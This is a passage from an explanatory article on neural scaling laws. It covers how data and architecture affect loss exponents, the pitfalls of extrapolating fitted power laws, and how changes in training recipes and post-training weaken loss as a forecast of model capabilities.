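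Barkeshli and colleagues ran the test on transformers in January 2026. Their simplest data came from a random walk on a graph of 8,192 points joined by about 50,000 randomly placed links. At each step, the walker moves to a randomly chosen neighbour, and the transformer has to predict which one. How often the walker visits each point does not follow a power law, and correlations between its positions fade exponentially with the number of steps between them.

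The loss still followed a power law. For curves in D, the power-law fit's squared error was about 24 times smaller than the best exponential fit's. Power laws in the loss therefore don't require power laws in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge that a power-law spectrum might still develop in the network's internal activations. Part of the older explanation would then still hold.

They then used more realistic data. One dataset was based on which tokens follow which in web text, and others were generated by transformers with one or two layers. The table gives the average exponents for two-layer networks trained with the same setup.

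| Training data | Estimated floor (nats) | Exponent for N | Exponent for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk on a graph | 2.6 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Token pairs from web text | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The floor for the random walk follows from the average number of neighbours, which is 13. The exponent for N halves and the exponent for D falls from 0.75 to 0.41 when the data changes from the random walk to real text, so exponents can depend on the data.

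A defender of fixed exponents can reply that the random walk doesn't meet the conditions for the one-third law. Its distributions are about as peaked as those of web text (both have an entropy of 29 per cent of the maximum), but its input is one of 8,192 separate points, so there is no continuous range of near-ties. A network that counted how often the walker took each link would have an exponent of 1. The data exponents vary much less among the four kinds of text, and the estimates for different model sizes have a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.09. The difference between 0.55 and 0.41 is therefore at most weak evidence that the exponent depends on the data.

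Changing the network moved the exponents too. With real web text and a different rule for scaling weights and learning rates, the exponent for N was 0.35 instead of 0.50 and that for D was 0.51 instead of 0.41, though the context length and batch size also differed between these experiments. With four layers instead of two, the exponent for D was 0.36, which is close to one third, but the difference from 0.41 is within the noise. Barkeshli and colleagues add that their exponents depend on which points they include in the fit, and that the random-walk results needed a careful search over learning rates.

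In other experiments with artificial data, the exponent also changes with the data. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) varied the Zipf exponent from 1.3 to 2.1 and found that the loss fell faster with D when rare items were less common. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), the theoretical loss follows a power law in training time even when feature frequencies don't follow one. The learning process produces this power law, but the data still determine its exponent, which is close to 1 if the frequencies fall exponentially with rank and close to 2 if they fall linearly.

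The evidence is weaker for natural text. The exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues predict for stories and Wikipedia differ by 0.044, only about 1.6 times the combined uncertainty. *Predictable Scale* (2025), which introduced the Farseer runs, found that the best data exponent depends on model size. This is hard to reconcile with any theory that has a single exponent, whether that exponent comes from text or from softmax.

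### Two terms that fall together

Liu and Gore argue that the data affect only the coefficients in the scaling law, while the exponents stay fixed. They accept that the exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 predicted by Cagnetta and colleagues match the early part of language-model training. To reconcile the two results, they propose that the exponent depends on the data early on, when a model's predictions are still flat, and that the one-third law applies once the predictions become peaked.

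The two theories also hold different things fixed. Cagnetta and colleagues studied a limited amount of text with enough training for the amount of text to be the only constraint. The softmax theory assumes unlimited fresh text and a limited number of steps. The loss of a very large network could therefore contain both terms:

loss = E + c/t^(1/3) + c′/D^(γ/(2κ)).

In a single pass, t and D grow together, so a fit would combine the two terms into one exponent. But the data term should dominate late in training rather than early, because it falls more slowly. If the two terms are equal at some point, and the exponents are 1/3 for t and 0.185 for D, the data term makes up about 74 per cent of their sum after t and D have each grown a thousandfold. The order that Liu and Gore propose is possible only if the data term is much smaller initially or its exponent rises later.

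Repeating data would separate the terms, because it increases t while D stays the same. Liu and Gore suggest that large-scale training may be limited more by steps than by unique text. If so, further passes over the same text should keep lowering the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over the same text helped almost as much as fresh text, but that the benefit faded with many more passes, so the amount of unique text matters too. A full test would vary the number of steps and the amount of unique text independently, for one architecture and several kinds of text. If the exponent for t stayed near one third across all of them while the exponent for D matched γ/(2κ) for each, each theory would be right about its own term.

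## Extending a fitted power law beyond its data

Forecasters use a fitted curve to predict the loss of models larger than any in the fit. The argument for doing this based on the infinite limit relies on five assumptions, any of which could fail. The argument is that if growing networks approach a limit at a power-law rate, the curve should continue beyond the data.

| Assumption | What would break it |
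|---|---|
| Trained networks approach a definite limit as they grow. | The output stays random at every size, as in plain networks whose depth grows in proportion to width. |
| The gap to the limit shrinks as a power of size. | The gap shrinks only logarithmically, or the spectrum of the data ends. |
| The measured models are so large that the slowest-shrinking term already dominates. | A term too small to notice at measured sizes shrinks more slowly than the rest. |
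| Data and training grow in step with the network. | Developers run out of new text, or longer training widens the gap faster than extra size closes it. |
| The recipe stays the same. | Developers change the architecture, the optimiser or the training text. |

A shortage of text would soon limit the gains from larger models. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.97 nats. Ten times as many parameters and tokens would lower the loss to 1.89. Without new text, ten times the parameters would lower it only to 1.93, and even an infinitely large network would lower it only to 1.89. Training on the same text repeatedly would help for a while.

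### Slopes that drift

The data alone can't show whether the slowest-shrinking term already dominates. Suppose the gap at size x is

x^(−0.5) + 0.1x^(−0.1).

At x = 1, the second, slower term makes up only 9 per cent of the total, so the curve looks like a power law with an exponent just below 0.5. The two terms are equal at about x = 316, and at x = 10^8 the second makes up 99 per cent. The last column of the table extends a power law drawn through the values at x = 1 and x = 100.

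| x | Local slope | True gap | Extrapolated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 10^4 | 0.18 | 0.050 | 0.024 |
| 10^8 | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.0005 |

The extrapolation is too low by a factor of 2 at 10^4 and a factor of 30 at 10^8.

A power law fitted to small models always predicts too low a loss for large ones when the gap between the loss and its floor is a sum of power-law terms with positive coefficients and different exponents. The curve's steepness on a log-log plot is then an average of the exponents, weighted by each term's share of the gap. The slowest-decaying term's share grows with model size, so the curve flattens. Forgetting to subtract the floor has the same effect, because the floor acts as a term with an exponent of zero.

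The local slope can also drift slowly enough to ignore. Liu and Gore's constants for the Chinchilla runs give a gap of 381/n + 2.98/L, where n is width and L is depth. If depth keeps growing as n^0.67, as it roughly did in those models, the two terms fall as N^(−0.37) and N^(−0.25), where N is the parameter count. At a width of 8,192 and 80 layers, the local slope in N is 0.32. After a thousandfold increase in N it is 0.29, and a straight-line forecast of the gap is only about 9 per cent too low. The larger risk comes from terms with much smaller exponents, which a fit to small models tends to count as part of the floor.

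### Predicted and observed bends

Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. In their fits, the lowest loss for a compute budget C fell as C^(−0.050). The best model size grew as C^0.73, which left the number of tokens to grow only as C^0.27. By their data law, the loss could then fall no faster than about C^(−0.026). Because these exponents differ, the two curves must cross, and beyond that point the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

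"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" puts the crossing at roughly 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens, 10^4 petaflop/s-days of compute (about 9 × 10^23 operations) and a loss of 1.7 nats. It warns that the sizes could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and conjectures that the loss at this point might be close to the entropy of text.

Chinchilla used about 6 × 10^23 operations, close to the predicted crossing, and the main change was the rule for dividing compute. When tokens grow as C^0.5, the 2020 data law allows the loss to fall as C^(−0.048), almost as fast as the compute law requires, so the conflict nearly disappears. The prediction was right that something would have to change, but the laws alone weren't enough to determine that it would be the allocation rule.

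In an appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues report that the line of lowest loss for each compute budget was curved on log-log axes, so projections from the smallest models differed from projections from larger ones. They didn't correct for this, but noted that the best models at very large budgets might be even smaller than they recommended. A floor on the loss would also bend a plot of the raw loss, but it wouldn't change the best model size.

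Caballero and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, built bends into the formula. With one break, it is

loss = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Well below x = d the exponent is c₀, and well above it the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Each additional break adds another factor of the same form, which lets the formula follow curves that rise before they fall. The formula fitted and extrapolated a wide range of vision and language results better than simpler formulas did.

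A formula with breaks still can't predict a break that the data haven't reached. If d is ten times the size of the largest model, c₁ is 0.2 and f is 0.5, the break changes the largest model's loss above the floor by only 0.1 per cent, which is too little to detect. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what anyone can predict from smaller models.

### The record of extrapolation

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI fitted a power law in compute, plus a constant floor, to models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the fit to accurately predict the model's final loss on its own internal code. The report gave no numerical error or compute figures, so outsiders can't judge how far a simpler method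 would have missed. This was also a single forecast for one training recipe, which OpenAI had designed to scale predictably.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 use much smaller models but publish more detail. Some of them concern a weakness in how researchers choose their runs. Many train every model in a fit on the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, worked out what such a fit can determine. If D = kN and both exponents equal α, the Chinchilla law becomes

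loss = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α.

The runs determine the sum in brackets but not A or B separately. Take α = 0.35 and k = 20 tokens per parameter. The pair A = 500, B = 2,000 gives the same sum as A = 850, B = 1,000, and for a model with a billion parameters both put the loss 0.85 nats above the floor. But at 200 tokens per parameter, the first pair gives 0.58 nats and the second gives 0.71. The fit can therefore be used to forecast the loss of larger models at the same ratio, but it is of little use for a small model trained on far more text.

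In practice, the exponents differ slightly, so runs at a single ratio give some information about A and B separately. Kricheli and colleagues proved that the condition number, which measures how unevenly the runs constrain the two coefficients, grows as the inverse square of the difference between the exponents. That difference is 0.02 in the refitted Chinchilla law instead of the published 0.06, so the condition number at a single ratio would be about nine times larger than the published values suggest. The original Chinchilla runs largely avoid this problem because their ratios range from 0.04 to 341.

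They derived a test for whether a set of ratios is varied enough and applied it to 24 published designs, of which 13 failed. Most of the 13 missed the target by less than a factor of four, so their fits are still usable but only weakly separate the contributions of N and D to the loss. They also trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. Designs that avoided fixed ratios predicted held-out losses better than a design with 12 fixed ratios in 97.3 per cent of comparisons. These models are tiny and share one architecture and training recipe, but the algebra doesn't depend on size.

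Other results that Kricheli and colleagues cite are mixed. In *DataDecide* (2025), eight versions of the scaling law, all fitted at 100 tokens per parameter, failed to beat a naive baseline based on models of a single size. The Farseer team trained about 1,000 models over a wide grid of N and D and reported a "433%" reduction in extrapolation error compared with the Chinchilla formula. An error can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so this presumably means that the Chinchilla formula's error was four or five times Farseer's.

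*ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares whole procedures for forecasting loss, from choosing the training runs to making the final prediction. For language models, it uses a statistical model fitted to 4,524 checkpoints from networks with 16 million to 1 billion parameters. This model estimates the loss of any configuration within seconds. Each procedure could use only runs of up to 10^19 operations and had to predict the lowest loss at 20 times that compute.

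No combination of methods was best for both language models and models that match images to text. Overall, the Chinchilla formula predicted the loss better than a power law without a floor. But when a search algorithm concentrated the runs on promising configurations, the simpler power law was more reliable for language models. Predicting the loss well didn't guarantee choosing a good model size, because the best size depends on the ratio of the fitted constants, which the losses determine only loosely. The statistical model had a root-mean-square error of 0.27 on held-out language-model runs, so small differences between procedures are weak evidence that one is better.

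Extrapolating by a factor of 20 is also a mild test. Suppose the true exponent for compute is 0.18, as on the refitted Chinchilla curve, and a forecaster uses 0.15. The predicted loss above the floor is 9 per cent too high after a 20-fold increase in compute, and 32 per cent too high after the 10,000-fold increase over which OpenAI had to extrapolate for GPT-4.

### When the recipe changes

OpenAI knew GPT-4's training recipe when it forecast the model's performance. Forecasting the frontier (the best models any developer will have) also requires predicting training recipes that don't exist yet.

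Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much public recipes improved between 2019 and 2025. They trained combinations of each year's model design and text collection with up to 10^19 operations. At that budget, better data was equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and better model designs to a 3.7-fold increase. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, so a curve fitted to the 2019 recipe would overstate the compute needed in 2025 by that factor. They compared the models on question-answering tests because loss on one fixed text would not fairly compare models trained on different texts.

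A 44-fold gain over six years is about 1.9-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which infers efficiency from published test scores, estimates about sixfold a year. If a sixfold gain is equivalent to using six times as much compute on the Chinchilla curve, it lowers the loss above the floor by 28 per cent with a training run of the same size.

Small experiments may understate such gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that work better in larger runs. In one invented example, a design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. The saving grows with compute as C^0.11, which would raise a compute exponent of 0.18 to 0.20. A new recipe can thus change the slope of the line as well as its height.

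In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, the 2020 paper's second author and a co-founder of Anthropic, said that compute tracks the frontier less accurately than outsiders expected, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

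Kaplan was responding to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. The losses are for base models, before any later training, on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Extending the earlier line by nine months would have predicted a fall of 0.017, whereas the later line gives 0.117.

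The horizontal axis is the date, so this bend isn't evidence against a scaling law. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot against training compute, which OpenAI has not published. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then combined a larger run with two years of accumulated research. If so, the power law for each training recipe may have held throughout, and the forecast by date failed because both compute and the recipe changed.

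Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a tokeniser splits the same text into fewer tokens, each token carries more information and the loss per token rises. The set of held-out code is also small, though Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

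### From loss to abilities

Even a perfect forecast of the loss doesn't predict what a model can do. The loss is an average over all tokens, while a task may depend on getting many in a row right. If a task needs 100 correct tokens in a row and the model gives each a probability of 0.95, it succeeds 0.6 per cent of the time. Raising the probability to 0.99 lowers the loss on these tokens by only 0.04 nats per token, but raises the success rate to 37 per cent.

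The base model's loss doesn't measure abilities added by later training. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and Kaplan points out that this stage doesn't affect pretraining loss. The table gives OpenAI models' losses and their scores on Anthropic's capability index, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
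|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both o1 and o3.

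Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect for models whose weights are public. Among reasoning models with the same base-model loss, scores on a general capability index rose 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier of such models, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models.

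Defenders of loss as a measure don't dispute that later training matters. Pachocki argues that most other methods use intelligence that comes from learning to predict data, so progress in prediction is the key trend to follow. Raschka finds it striking that loss still correlates so well with perceived performance. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

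The loss can also improve faster than measured abilities. OpenAI's losses broke their trend in 2026, but two capability indices did not, according to a METR research note described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs before they answer, a gain that the loss on a fixed text doesn't measure.
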